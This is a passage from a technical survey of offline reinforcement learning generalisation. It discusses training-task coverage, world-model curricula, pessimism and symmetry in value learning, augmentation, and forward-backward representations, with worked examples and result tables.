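Their experiments with network size support the explanation. On a fixed RWARE dataset, they varied the network's size from 116,000 to 13 million parameters. Larger networks achieved higher returns on both training and test tasks, with consistent gains up to 6.2 million parameters. Earlier work on single tasks had found the smallest of these widths best. In the three easier settings, performance stopped improving at much smaller sizes. So a larger network seems to help when the data contain enough different tasks to use its capacity, and the measured effect of one factor depends on the values of the others. If performance stops improving as tasks are added, the network may just be too small to make use of more.

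### Distance to the nearest training task

Hidaoui and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why more tasks help. They define the distance between tasks z and z′ as the largest value, over all states and actions, of

|R_z(s,a) − R_z′(s,a)| + (γR_max / (1−γ)) × TV(T_z, T_z′).

R_max is the highest possible reward for one step. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two tasks give every next state the same probability and 1 if they never lead to the same next state. The theory assumes that the tasks vary smoothly, meaning that for some constant L, no policy's return differs between two tasks by more than L times the distance between them.

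Let r be the distance from a test task to the nearest training task, and suppose the trained policy is within ε of the best return on every training task. Its loss on the test task, compared with the best policy there, is then at most

ε + 2Lr.

The proof has three steps. Evaluating the test task's best policy on the nearest training task instead lowers its return by at most Lr. On that training task, the trained policy's return is at most ε below that of any policy, including this one. Evaluating the trained policy on the test task instead lowers its return by at most another Lr.

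More training tasks can reduce r, and a larger network can reduce ε. The experiments show effects in the same direction, but the bound gives little information about their size. In the T-maze with γ = 0.9, two mazes whose slip probabilities differ by δ are 10δ apart, and the argument gives L = 10, so 2Lr is 200δ. For a difference of one percentage point, the bound allows a loss of 2, even though the best possible return is 0.81. The real loss is zero, because going up, up, right is best in both mazes. If the two mazes have exits on opposite sides, the bound is 200.

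The smoothness assumption is also demanding. Hidaoui and colleagues note that it may fail when the structure changes abruptly between tasks. In a maze, for example, a single extra wall can make the best route useless.

Nobody can compute these distances for a real warehouse, so Hidaoui and colleagues use a substitute called proxy coverage. They describe each task by two numbers, such as the numbers of shelves and robots in RWARE, rescale both numbers to between 0 and 1, and measure the distance from each test task to its nearest training task. Coverage is 1 minus that distance. On the robot scale, for example, a test task with 32 robots is 0.8 away from a training task with eight.

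They report that coverage increases with the number of training tasks in every setting, consistent with the theory. But coverage could hardly fall, because adding a task never makes the nearest one farther away. Comparing the settings is more informative, and the results count against coverage as a measure. Coverage rose steeply in LBF, where returns improved least, and levelled off early in Connector, where returns nearly tripled. One reason may be that coverage is measured relative to each setting's starting point, and LBF agents already did fairly well after training on one task. A fairer test would plot the return on each of the 34 test tasks against that task's distance from the training data.

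### Generating the missing environments

Recording more environments may be expensive or impossible. Researchers can instead generate experience with a world model, a network that learns from recordings to predict what the agent will observe next and what reward it will receive. The agent can then practise inside the model. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes an agent trained this way, the first to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft from recordings alone. Obtaining them takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

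*Imagined Autocurricula* applies the idea to unseen Procgen levels. Its method, IMAC, works as follows.

1. The researchers record a million transitions per game on 200 levels. Expert, half-trained and random players contribute a third each.
2. They train a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in five steps, to produce the next screen from the last four screens and actions.
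3. They train a second network to predict rewards and the end of the episode. It makes ten separate predictions, and the agent receives their average.
4. They freeze both networks and let an agent play inside them. Every imagined episode starts from a recorded situation and lasts between 5 and 22 steps.
5. A curriculum chooses what the agent practises. About half the time it tries a random recorded situation and a random length, and otherwise it returns to earlier situations that scored highly.
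6. The trained agent plays new levels of the real game.

The score in step 5 measures how much better things turned out than the agent expected. At each step, the program calculates

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where V is the agent's estimate of future return, and it counts only positive values. Suppose the agent values its situation at 0.5 and moves, without a reward, to one that it values at 0.8. With IMAC's discount factor of 0.985, δ is 0.29. Had it moved to a situation worth 0.3, δ would have been negative and would have counted as zero. The idea is that pleasant surprises mark situations from which the agent still has something to learn.

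The table shows returns on unseen levels, averaged over three runs. The "Model only" column is for an agent that trained in the same world model, starting from random situations, with random episode lengths and no curriculum.

| Game | BC | CQL | IQL | BCQ | Model only | IMAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coinrun | 5.31 | 5.12 | 4.96 | 4.33 | 5.36 | 6.20 |
| Ninja | 4.22 | 3.29 | 3.11 | 3.14 | 4.33 | 5.15 |
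| Jumper | 3.92 | 2.24 | 2.35 | 2.29 | 4.11 | 5.78 |
| Maze | 4.03 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 1.83 | 4.62 | 5.41 |
| Caveflyer | 3.12 | 1.89 | 1.45 | 2.21 | 3.02 | 3.87 |
| Heist | 2.10 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 2.19 | 2.91 |
| Miner | 4.68 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 4.55 | 5.61 |

IMAC has a higher return than every baseline, including both transformers, in all seven games, and its leads are large compared with the variation between runs. The stated gain of 35% in maze should be 25%, however, because the best baseline there was the Decision Transformer, which earned 4.32. In heist, IMAC's return of 2.91 is below the 3.15 that Keshari's random player earned on unseen levels.

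The world model alone contributed little. Averaged over the seven games, BC earned 3.91, the agent with the model but no curriculum 4.03, and IMAC 4.99. About nine tenths of IMAC's improvement over BC came with the curriculum, which changes which recorded situations the agent practises from without adding recordings or levels. This suggests that much of the gain comes from making better use of the 200 levels, although the curriculum only works because the model lets the agent try new actions in them.

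The researchers interpret the results differently, suggesting that the agent explores a richer range of scenarios than the data contain, which in effect enlarges the training distribution. That may be true of behaviour and state coverage. It is harder to say whether the model generates anything that counts as a new level, because an imagined episode of at most 22 steps cannot go far from the recorded screen where it starts. Comparing the layouts in imagined episodes with those of the 200 levels would help to settle this. Returns on the training levels would also help, because a method that only learned those levels better could also do better on new ones.

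The curriculum also gives high scores to situations where the world model wrongly predicts a reward, much as ordinary Q-learning favours actions whose values it overestimates. Disagreement among the ten separate reward predictions could reveal such errors, but the score ignores it and the agent learns from the average prediction. Short episodes limit the harm because errors have little time to build up.

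### What a model can recombine and what it cannot invent

Everything a world model generates comes from its recordings and the assumptions built into its network. Suppose a green square marks the exit in every recorded T-maze, and the exit is on the right when the walls are blue and on the left when they are red. A model that represents wall colour separately from exit position could generate a blue maze with its exit on the left. Practising there would teach the agent to follow the green square and ignore wall colour, and it would then be able to handle a real maze of that kind.

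However, the recordings do not show that such a maze exists. They are equally consistent with blue walls always meaning an exit on the right. The useful new maze comes from assuming that colour and exit vary independently. If that assumption is wrong, the agent practises for mazes it will never meet.

If every recorded exit is on the right, the dataset has no other exit positions for the model to recombine. The model may generate a green square on the left, but the dataset has no examples of the agent entering one there, so any reward it predicts for doing so is a guess.

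In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks and found that its errors concentrated where the data were thin. Given an unfamiliar maze, the model could put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data. This error can arise in the part of the network that compresses and redraws the screen, before the model predicts any steps. An agent that practised in this model would learn a route through the wrong maze, even though the images would look normal.

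Some of these errors come from underusing data that is already available. In Hansen and Wang's dataset, the 20 largest tasks account for 26% of the frames and the 20 smallest for 0.7%. Sampling training examples evenly across tasks instead of frames reduced the errors without additional resources. Hidaoui and colleagues found a similar benefit when they gave every task an equal share of each training batch.

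For entirely new environments, Hansen and Wang had to collect new recordings. They generated candidate action sequences inside the model, estimated how unreliable its predictions were for each, and carried out the sequence with the least reliable predictions in the real environment. One of their estimates measures how much the model's predictions of the same next screen differ when they start from different random noise. With as few as 50 real trajectories chosen this way, the model adapted to environments it had never seen almost as well as it did with recordings made by people.

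## Pessimism, symmetry and what a policy should ignore

Pessimism protects offline value learning from overestimated actions, but several researchers suspect that the usual methods are too pessimistic to generalise well. For example, Mazoure, Kostrikov and colleagues (2021) call CQL "perhaps overly pessimistic for generalization purposes" in *Improving Zero-shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning using Generalized Similarity Functions*.

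### The argument against too much pessimism

The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The recordings lack some good actions, especially when actions are continuous quantities such as forces.
2. A network's value estimates for actions close to the recorded ones are partly right.
3. Strong pessimism throws this information away, because it pushes those estimates far down or never uses them.
4. The policy therefore stays close to the recorded behaviour and misses improvements.
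5. A policy that generalises badly to new actions will also generalise badly to new environments.

*Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) makes the clearest case for the first four steps. Its method assigns each unrecorded action a value just below that of the best recorded one. At the junction of the T-maze, going right is worth 1, and the network might estimate 5 for going down. The method would lower that estimate to about 0.99. This is still above the true value of 0.81, but it does no harm because going right has a higher value. On most of the simulated walking and running tasks in D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, the method outperformed strong earlier ones, especially when the data came from non-experts.

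*Doubly Mild Generalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes two opposite mistakes. Over-generalisation means trusting the network's estimates for actions that are not in the data. Non-generalisation means ignoring those estimates entirely, as methods that learn only from recorded actions do, and it hurts performance when the data lack the best actions.

This work does not support step 5. Lyu and colleagues test generalisation by letting the agent keep learning through interaction after offline training, without introducing new environments. The fully recorded T-maze is a counterexample to step 5, because it has no unrecorded actions to be pessimistic about and the policy still fails when the exit moves.

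Weltevrede and colleagues studied new environments directly and concluded that a policy can generalise perfectly despite extreme pessimism if the pessimism follows the same pattern wherever the same behaviour is right.

### A robot arm on a circle

The test problem is the Rotational Reacher, a two-jointed robot arm whose hand has to reach a target. The arm's shoulder sits on a circle around the target. It is at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees in the four training environments, and can be at any angle in the test environments.

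If the shoulder moves 30 degrees around the circle and the rest of the arm turns with it, the same joint torques still bring the hand to the target. The best policy should therefore ignore the rotation. But the rotation changes the network's inputs, and training on four angles does not guarantee that the network will treat 30 degrees like 0.

The mathematical language for this is group theory. A set of transformations is a group if it includes doing nothing, if every transformation in it has another that undoes it, and if performing two in a row always amounts to a single one from the set. The four quarter turns form a group called C₄. It is a subgroup of SO(2), the group of all rotations in the plane. A function f is invariant to a group if, for every transformation g in it,

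f(g·s) = f(s),

and equivariant if its output transforms along with its input, so that f(g·s) = g·f(s). In the Reacher, the optimal Q-values are invariant to rotation. In a T-maze with a visible exit, the best policy is equivariant to reflection, because in the mirror image of the maze "right" becomes "left".

### Two theorems

To isolate the effect of pessimism, Weltevrede and colleagues modify Q-values by hand instead of running an offline algorithm. They lower some of the optimal Q-values and train a network to reproduce the resulting values in the states that an optimal policy visits in the training environments. The level of pessimism, η, is the largest amount by which they lower any value.

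Their first theorem concerns pessimistic values that are the same at all four training angles. It assumes that the network is infinitely wide, that the test states are rotated copies of training states, and that the pessimistic values still rank an optimal action highest in every training state. If that action's value exceeds the others by more than a certain threshold, then with high probability the network's policy is optimal at every test angle, however large η is.

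The proof starts from an average over infinitely many networks with different random starting weights. If the training values are symmetric under quarter turns, the average has exactly the same symmetry. At other angles, its error depends on the distance to the nearest training angle. A single network probably stays close to the average. If the total error is at most 0.2, training values of 1 and 0.4 could at worst become 0.8 and 0.6 at a test angle, so the better action still has the higher value. With an error of 0.35, they could become 0.65 and 0.75, and the worse action would have the higher value.

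The second theorem is that mild pessimism can generalise worse than extreme pessimism if it breaks the symmetry. The proof uses an agent that starts somewhere on a circle and has three actions. Action 1 ends the episode with a reward, and actions 2 and 3 do nothing. The first four rows below give the training values for a reward of 1, γ = 0.9 and η = 1.

| Angle | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
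|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 90° | 1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 180° | 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 270° | 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| 45° (test) | 1 | 0.4 | 1.11 |

Action 1 has the highest value at every training angle, so the policy is optimal there. But plotting the values of actions 2 and 3 against each other puts the four training points on a circle, and each quarter turn of the agent moves the point a quarter of the way round. A network that continues this pattern will output the values in the last row at 45 degrees. The agent then chooses action 3, which does not change the state, so it repeats that action forever and earns 0.

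The failure depends on how the network interpolates between training angles. A network that interpolated linearly would give action 3 a value of 0.9 at 45 degrees and choose correctly.

The proofs also have a gap. To show that the threshold doesn't depend on η, Weltevrede and colleagues assume that because a pessimistic value is lower than the true value, it is also no larger in magnitude. But a lower value can be larger in magnitude, as −100 is compared with 1. Without this assumption, the possible error grows with η. The first theorem may still hold where pessimism also increases the best action's lead, but probably only if the training angles are close enough together. The proof of the second theorem uses the same assumption.

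### What happened in the Reacher

In experiments that don't rely on the proofs, Weltevrede and colleagues trained networks of ordinary size on both kinds of pessimistic values and tested them at 100 new angles. The arm had nine possible actions, each a pair of torques. The table gives average returns over 50 runs, and a return of 1 is about the best possible.

| Level of pessimism η | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
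|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, training | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Symmetric, test | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Asymmetric, training | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Asymmetric, test | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.23 |

At the highest level of pessimism, the test return is 0.99 with symmetric values and 0.23 with asymmetric ones. However, the network with asymmetric values also did badly on its training angles, so much of that difference comes from a failure to learn. The comparison at η = 1 is cleaner because both networks are perfect in training, and their test scores are 0.99 with symmetric values and 0.68 with asymmetric ones.

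Even this comparison changes both the symmetry and the best action's lead. The symmetric values lower all eight inferior actions by η, so more pessimism gives the best action a bigger lead, which is probably why the test return rises from 0.76 to 0.99. The asymmetric values lower only two actions by large amounts, and only at some angles. The other six stay just 0.01 below their true values. A fairer baseline for the 0.68 is therefore the 0.76 that symmetric values earn at η = 0.01. By that comparison, breaking the symmetry lowers the return by about 0.08. Giving both networks the same lead at every level of η would measure this effect properly.

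In both theorems and in this experiment, the pessimistic values rank a best action first throughout training. That can be true even if Lyu and colleagues are right to worry that, when the best action is missing from the data, pessimism may rank it below a recorded one.

### How uneven data break the symmetry

An offline algorithm lowers its value estimates where recordings are scarce, so its pessimism depends on how the data are distributed and isn't set by hand.

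The harmful values in the three-action example could easily arise this way. Suppose the penalty for an action with N recordings is 1/√N. If the dataset has 10,000 recordings of action 2 at each of 0 and 270 degrees but only one at each of 90 and 180, the action's pessimistic values at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees are 0.89, −0.1, −0.1 and 0.89. These are almost exactly the numbers in the table, although the action does nothing at any angle. PERM's penalties, which it computes separately for each environment, would be just as uneven.

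Balanced recordings would solve the problem, but an offline learner has to use the data it is given. A researcher who knows the symmetry can impose it during training in two ways.

### Augmented data or a consistency loss

Data augmentation adds transformed copies of the recordings. In the Reacher, it rotates a copy of each recorded state by a random quarter turn and keeps the action the same. The algorithm trains on both versions.

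The alternative is a consistency loss. The algorithm trains only on the original recordings, with an additional term that penalises the network for giving different outputs before and after the transformation:

L = L_offline(s) + λ ‖f(s) − f(g·s)‖².

Here f(s) is the network's list of scores for the nine actions, and λ sets the strength of the term. The term depends only on whether the network treats both versions alike, not on which action is right.

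Weltevrede and colleagues recorded ten episodes at a single angle, then tested each method at random angles. The expert data come from a trained agent. In the suboptimal data, the agent acted at random 60% of the time. The mixed data are half expert and half suboptimal. The table shows average test returns over 20 runs.

| Algorithm and data | Neither | Augmented data | Consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
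| IQL, expert | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| IQL, mixed | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| IQL, suboptimal | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| CQL, expert | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| CQL, mixed | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| CQL, suboptimal | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Building quarter-turn symmetry into the policy roughly doubles the return in every row. The recordings cover only one angle and contain no evidence about the others, so this gain comes from an assumption the researcher supplied.

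The consistency loss has a large further advantage with IQL on imperfect data. Weltevrede and colleagues attribute this to the loss putting symmetry ahead of accuracy, which fits their theory. When they applied the loss to the network's last hidden layer instead of its output, IQL scored only 0.67 on the mixed data, perhaps because the final layer could still treat the angles differently.

With CQL, though, the advantage is 0.02 on mixed data and zero on suboptimal data, so their description of the two sets of results as qualitatively similar is generous. They also tuned the consistency loss's extra setting, λ, by testing policies at separate validation angles, which is not possible with the recordings alone.

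The theorems are about symmetric values, but imposing symmetry only on IQL's value networks had no effect. On mixed data, the return was 0.33 with the consistency loss and 0.34 without it. IQL's policy is a separate network that learns from the values of the original recordings, so it never benefits from correct values at other angles and has to be symmetric itself.

### Averaging several copies of a policy

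Even when no symmetry group is known, a researcher can still try to make the policy less sensitive to irrelevant differences, for example by training several networks on the same data and averaging them. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*. They used policy distillation, in which a new network learns to reproduce a trained agent's behaviour. Behaviour cloning is the special case in which the new network is trained only on recorded actions.

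The networks agree on the training states, but elsewhere each depends on its random starting weights. Averaging cancels part of this randomness. For N infinitely wide networks and a teacher that is optimal in the training environments, the loss at test angles is at most

K × (κC₁ + C₂/√N),

where K, C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the problem and the networks. The bound also requires small changes of state or action to have small effects. κ measures the distance from the worst test angle to the nearest training angle. If that angle is α, κ is 2 sin(α/2). More networks shrink only the second term, and more training angles shrink the first.

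The Reacher experiments varied both. Training return was about 1.17 throughout, measured on a different scale from returns in the later paper.

| Training angles | Networks | κ | Test return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.39 | 1.11 |

Adding training environments with four new angles raised the return by 0.33. Adding 99 networks raised it by less, 0.20, but required no new data.

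In a harder version, each of the four training environments also had its own starting pose for the arm. A network distilled from the teacher's ordinary episodes scored 0.39 on the test. Adding episodes that started from the other environments' poses, rotated to match, raised the score to 0.48, and adding episodes from random poses instead raised it to 0.49. So extra data from the same environments helped even when it did not follow the symmetry.

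The idea also worked in Four Rooms, a grid maze with no obvious symmetry. The teacher, a PPO agent, earned 0.92 in training and 0.74 in new mazes. Averaging ten networks distilled from more varied episodes gave significantly better results than the teacher in new mazes. In these episodes, an exploring agent first moved to an unusual position and the teacher then took over. Collecting them took about 12% as many steps as training the teacher. Ten behaviour cloning networks trained on such episodes also beat a single network cloned from the teacher's ordinary episodes. But when half the data came directly from the exploring agent, cloning did much worse because the networks also copied the aimless exploration. Someone with a fixed dataset can average several networks but cannot collect the varied episodes.

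### Grouping situations with similar futures

Mazoure and colleagues instead try to learn from the recordings which differences between screens don't matter. Screens from two game levels may look different but call for similar decisions. Their method, generalised similarity functions (GSF), treats screens as similar if similar things happen after them.

1. For each level, it estimates a discounted sum of some future signal, usually the reward, under the behaviour policy.
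2. It ranks the screens of each level by this estimate and divides them into seven equal groups, from lowest to highest.
3. It trains the network to predict a screen's group from its internal representation, which pulls together screens from the same group in different levels.
4. At the same time, it trains CQL on that representation.

Ranking within each level makes levels with different reward scales comparable. Suppose the exit is worth 1 in a blue T-maze and 10 in a red one. The values of A, B and J are 0.81, 0.9 and 1 in the blue maze and 8.1, 9 and 10 in the red one. Their ranks are the same in both mazes, so the method pairs the two junctions and learns to ignore the colour.

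Grouping by future actions, an obvious alternative, can separate situations that are nearly the same. In the game climber, Mazoure and colleagues found two levels with nearly the same underlying states and values in which the same agent acted very differently. Grouping by value can instead merge situations that need different actions, such as a junction that is worth 1 whether the exit is on the right or the left. Only the CQL part of the training distinguishes those two situations.

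Mazoure and colleagues recorded five million transitions on 200 levels of each Procgen game, from a PPO agent that took some random actions. On new levels, GSF with the reward signal did better than plain CQL in 11 of the 16 games and better than behaviour cloning in 14. Most of its gains over CQL were modest, but those in climber and jumper were large. Plain CQL beat cloning in ten games, whereas cloning usually won in Mediratta and colleagues' tests. Here too, the ranking seems to depend on the data and the network.

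GSF needs no transformation group, but it requires a label for each recording's level. Its theory also assumes that levels differ only in appearance and share the same dynamics and rewards.

### Learning how far a symmetry extends

*Equivariant Data Augmentation for Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pinneri, Bechtle and colleagues, 2023) presents a method called EDAS. The researcher chooses the type of transformation, shifts of the state by a fixed amount, and EDAS learns how large the shifts may be.

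It first trains a model f of the dynamics. If shifting the state by u makes no difference to the physics, then

f(s + u, a) = s′ + u,

where s′ is the recorded next state. EDAS draws u from a range that it tries to make as wide as possible, with a penalty when the two sides of the equation differ. It then adds shifted copies of the recordings to the dataset and trains an ordinary offline algorithm.

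In one test, an agent pushes a point mass around an arena. All 100 recorded trajectories end at the centre, and a policy trained on them earned no reward when the goal was elsewhere. Shifting a path to the centre 10 cm to the right gives a path to a goal 10 cm right of the centre. EDAS learned to shift positions as far as the arena's edges but not to shift velocities, which is correct because an object with a different velocity ends up somewhere else. A policy trained on the augmented data did about as well on new goals as on the training goal. Augmentation gave the same result on a two-joint arm, where EDAS learned to shift only the shoulder's angle. Pinneri and colleagues point out that this works only because gravity doesn't act on the arm. Both tasks are very simple, and the agent could see the new goals.

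They also added noise to all data from the right half of the point mass's arena. With this noise, a version of EDAS that compares the error on shifted states with the error on the original ones almost stopped shifting states from side to side.

### When the symmetry is false

A wrong assumption about symmetry can make an agent perform worse than it would with no such assumption. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the centre of a grid, with γ = 0.9. It starts two cells east, north, west or south of the centre, and a crate blocks the direct path from the north. The dataset has one expert episode from each start. From the east, west and south, the expert walks straight to the centre, for a return of 0.9. From the north, it takes four steps to go round the crate, for a return of 0.73. A value learner restricted to the recorded actions reproduces these routes and averages 0.86.

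If a researcher overlooks the crate and adds copies of every episode rotated by quarter turns, the dataset will contain three artificial episodes that start in the north and go straight through the crate. The learner estimates the value of that route at 0.9, chooses it over the real one, and pushes against the crate forever. Its return from the north is 0, and its average return falls to 0.68.

Pessimism does not prevent this, because the false route now has three times as many recordings as the true one.

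Angelotti, Drougard and Chanel (2021), in *Expert-Guided Symmetry Detection in Markov Decision Processes*, test a symmetry before using it. They transform every recorded transition and count how many of the results already occur in the data. If the share exceeds a chosen threshold, they accept the symmetry and add the remaining results to the data. In the crate example, a quarter turn takes four of the ten recorded steps to steps that are also in the data, so a threshold of 30% would accept the rotation and one of 50% would reject it. But the count would be the same if there were no crate and the expert had taken a detour. Augmentation is most useful where recordings are missing, which is also where the data offer the least evidence for or against it. The dynamics model in EDAS has the same limitation, since it may wrongly predict that the agent can walk through a crate if the data contain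 no collision with it.

In *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) study a similar obstacle and prove a bound on the error it can cause. If a false symmetry causes an error of at most δ in any single update, the final Q-values can be wrong by up to δ/(1−γ), or 10δ when γ is 0.9. They propose using the symmetry only where it holds. Two networks predict the next state, one forced to respect the symmetry and one without that constraint. Where their predictions disagree most, the agent switches to updates that don't use the symmetry. In grid worlds and simulated robot tasks, this worked better than imposing the symmetry everywhere or relaxing it everywhere.

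Their agents learned by acting, so they could walk into the crate and record what happened. An offline agent's free network would have nothing to learn from there unless the dataset already included a collision.

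## New rewards in an environment whose dynamics are known

Moving a wall or a crate changes what an action does. If only the reward changes, every recorded transition is still correct, but the agent does not know what the user now wants.

No dataset can supply knowledge of which reward the agent will face at test time. Suppose the exit of the T-maze is closed, so that L and R are both dead ends, and a user wants the agent in one of them. The agent starts at J, makes one move, and gets a reward of 1 if it enters the cell the user wants. If it goes right with probability p, its expected reward is p when the user wants R and 1 − p when the user wants L. If the user is equally likely to want either cell, the average is 0.5 for every p, even if the dataset contains every possible move. To earn the other 0.5, the agent needs information about the reward at test time.

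### Four ways to specify a reward

A user can provide this information as

- a goal state, such as L, with a reward of 1 there and 0 elsewhere;
- a text instruction, such as WebShop's unseen shopping requests, if the agent has learned from its data what the words mean;
- labelled samples, which are states with the reward for each;
- a reward function, a rule that gives the reward in any state.

A reward function is the most useful way to specify a new task, because the agent can apply it to its own recordings and label as many samples as it needs. If nobody can write the function down, someone has to score states by hand or let the agent collect rewards in the environment. A goal state is easy to specify but cannot express "reach the nearer of two exits" or "reach the exit without entering the kitchen".

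### Separating the reward from the dynamics

For a fixed policy, the future states an agent visits depend on the dynamics but not on the reward. The agent can therefore first learn to predict these states and add the reward later.

The successor measure of a policy π is the expected discounted number of visits to each state s′ after taking action a in state s and then following π:

M^π(s,a,s′) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ₊₁ = s′ | s, a, π), with t = 0, 1, 2, …

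If the reward depends on the state the agent enters, the Q-value is the sum over time of γᵗ times the expected reward at each step. The expected reward is itself a sum over states of probability times reward. Adding up over time first gives

Q(s,a) = Σ_s′ M^π(s,a,s′) r(s′).

With continuous states, the sum becomes an integral.

*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) tests algorithms on a process with three states. In state 0, the agent can stay or move to state 1 or state 2. Once in state 1 or 2, it stays there. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9, and let π be the policy that moves from state 0 to state 1. Reward A is 1 in state 1 and 0.5 in state 2, reward B is 0.5 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, and both are 0 in state 0.

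| First action in state 0 | Visits to 0 | Visits to 1 | Visits to 2 | Q for reward A | Q for reward B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Move to 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Move to 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 |

The same visits give the Q-values for both rewards. For reward B, they show that moving to state 2 is better than following π. But the value of 4.5 for staying is calculated for an agent that then moves to state 1. Under the best policy for reward B, the agent would move to state 2 instead, and staying would be worth 9. To find the best policy for any reward, an agent needs the successor measures of many policies.

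All of this applies to one set of dynamics. Agents trained this way are usually called behaviour foundation models, and *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines them for a given dynamical system. If the data mix several dynamics, a single successor measure cannot be correct for all of them.

### Forward-backward representations

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, introduced a way to learn a whole family of policies and their successor measures together. Their forward-backward (FB) method gives each policy a label z, a list of d numbers, and trains two networks that also output lists of d numbers. F(s,a,z) describes where the agent will go from s after taking action a and then following policy π_z. B(s′) describes how agents get to s′. The method trains them so that

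M^π_z(s,a,s′) ≈ F(s,a,z)·B(s′) ρ(s′),

where the dot means multiplying the lists item by item and adding up the results, and ρ(s′) is the share of the data in state s′. The policy π_z takes the action with the highest F(s,a,z)·z.

At test time, the agent computes a task vector from the reward:

z_r = Σ_s′ ρ(s′) r(s′) B(s′).

The vector z_r is the average of reward times B over the recorded states, so a few thousand samples labelled with rewards can give a good estimate of it without further training. Substituting the approximation into the formula for Q gives Q(s,a) ≈ F(s,a,z_r)·z_r. If the approximation is exact, the policy with label z_r is optimal because it always takes the action with the highest value under its own Q-function.

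In the three-state example, suppose each state makes up a third of the data. With d = 3, one solution is B(0) = (3, 0, 0), B(1) = (0, 3, 0) and B(2) = (0, 0, 3), and F is the list of expected visits. The task vector is then the reward itself, (0, 1, 0.5) for A and (0, 0.5, 1) for B. With the second vector, F describes a policy that moves to state 2, and the value of staying is now correctly 9.

The labelled samples should come from the same distribution as the training data. If 60% of the samples came from state 2 and 20% from each of the other states, the task vector for reward A would be (0, 0.6, 0.9). The agent would then move to state 2 and earn 5 instead of 10, even though every label was correct.

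Task vectors can also express more than a single goal. For a goal g, the vector is B(g). To avoid a place h on the way, the user subtracts a multiple of B(h), and to reach the nearer of two goals, the user adds their vectors. Touati and Ollivier showed successful examples of both, but measured success rates only for single goals. In Ms. Pacman, where the goals were 148 positions on the screen, FB with a large enough d matched an algorithm designed for reaching goals. Their agents collected their own data during training, although the method can also use a fixed dataset.

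### What a short task vector loses

Suppose d = 2 in the three-state example, and training produces B(0) = (3, 0) and B(1) = B(2) = (0, 3). The task vectors for rewards A and B are then both (0, 1.5), so the agent must follow the same policy for both. If that policy moves to state 1 or 2, it earns 10 under one reward and 5 under the other. This can happen even when the recordings are complete, because two numbers cannot represent every possible reward on three states.

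In larger environments, a small d tends to blur rewards in space. With d = 25, the agent in Touati and Ollivier's grid maze often stopped right next to its goal, because the low-rank approximation keeps long-range patterns of movement but loses local detail. Navigation does not need a very large d. About 100 was enough in Ms. Pacman, and Touati and Ollivier argue that 2n is enough for an n-dimensional grid.

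Zheng and colleagues proved that an exact representation for rewards on state-action pairs requires d to be at least the number of pairs. The three-state process has nine pairs, and a robot with continuous positions and forces has infinitely many. If d is smaller, some reward functions produce arbitrarily large errors in the estimated optimal values.

That is less serious than it sounds, because multiplying a reward by 1,000 also multiplies its values, and the errors in them, by 1,000. If rewards are bounded, so is the loss. Touati and Ollivier showed that if F·B has an average error of at most ε, measured relative to ρ, the resulting policy is within 3ε r_max/(1−γ) of the best return, where r_max is the largest absolute reward. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this bound is 30ε. Performance in practice depends on whether the representation can distinguish the rewards that users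 ask for.

### Small and narrow datasets

FB has the same weakness as ordinary Q-learning on fixed data, because its training targets also rely on estimates for actions that the data may not contain. In FB, however, overestimates can spread for every task vector.

*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (Jeen, Bewley and Cullen, 2024) measured the effect in a simulated maze. As the datasets became smaller and less varied, predicted values rose while actual returns stayed low.

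Their remedy adapts CQL. Value-conservative FB (VC-FB) applies CQL's penalty to F(s,a,z)·z for random task vectors, so the pessimism covers many possible rewards. Measure-conservative FB (MC-FB) applies it to F(s,a,z)·B(s′), the predicted time the agent will spend in a recorded state s′. In effect, MC-FB assumes that an action missing from the data leads to none of the recorded states. That is pessimistic only if rewards are never negative, as Jeen and colleagues assume. If entering a forbidden cell gives a reward of −1, underestimating visits to it makes an untried action look safer than it is.

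One test used maze data with every leftward move removed. The remaining moves were enough to reach two goals. FB reached neither, while VC-FB reached both.

The main experiments used 17 tasks with two simulated walking robots, a robot arm and a maze. The data came from three exploration methods, and the researchers kept 100,000 transitions from each dataset. The table shows interquartile mean returns over all tasks and datasets.

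| Data | FB | MC-FB | VC-FB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 transitions | 99 | 136 | 148 |
| Full datasets | 256 | 271 | 267 |

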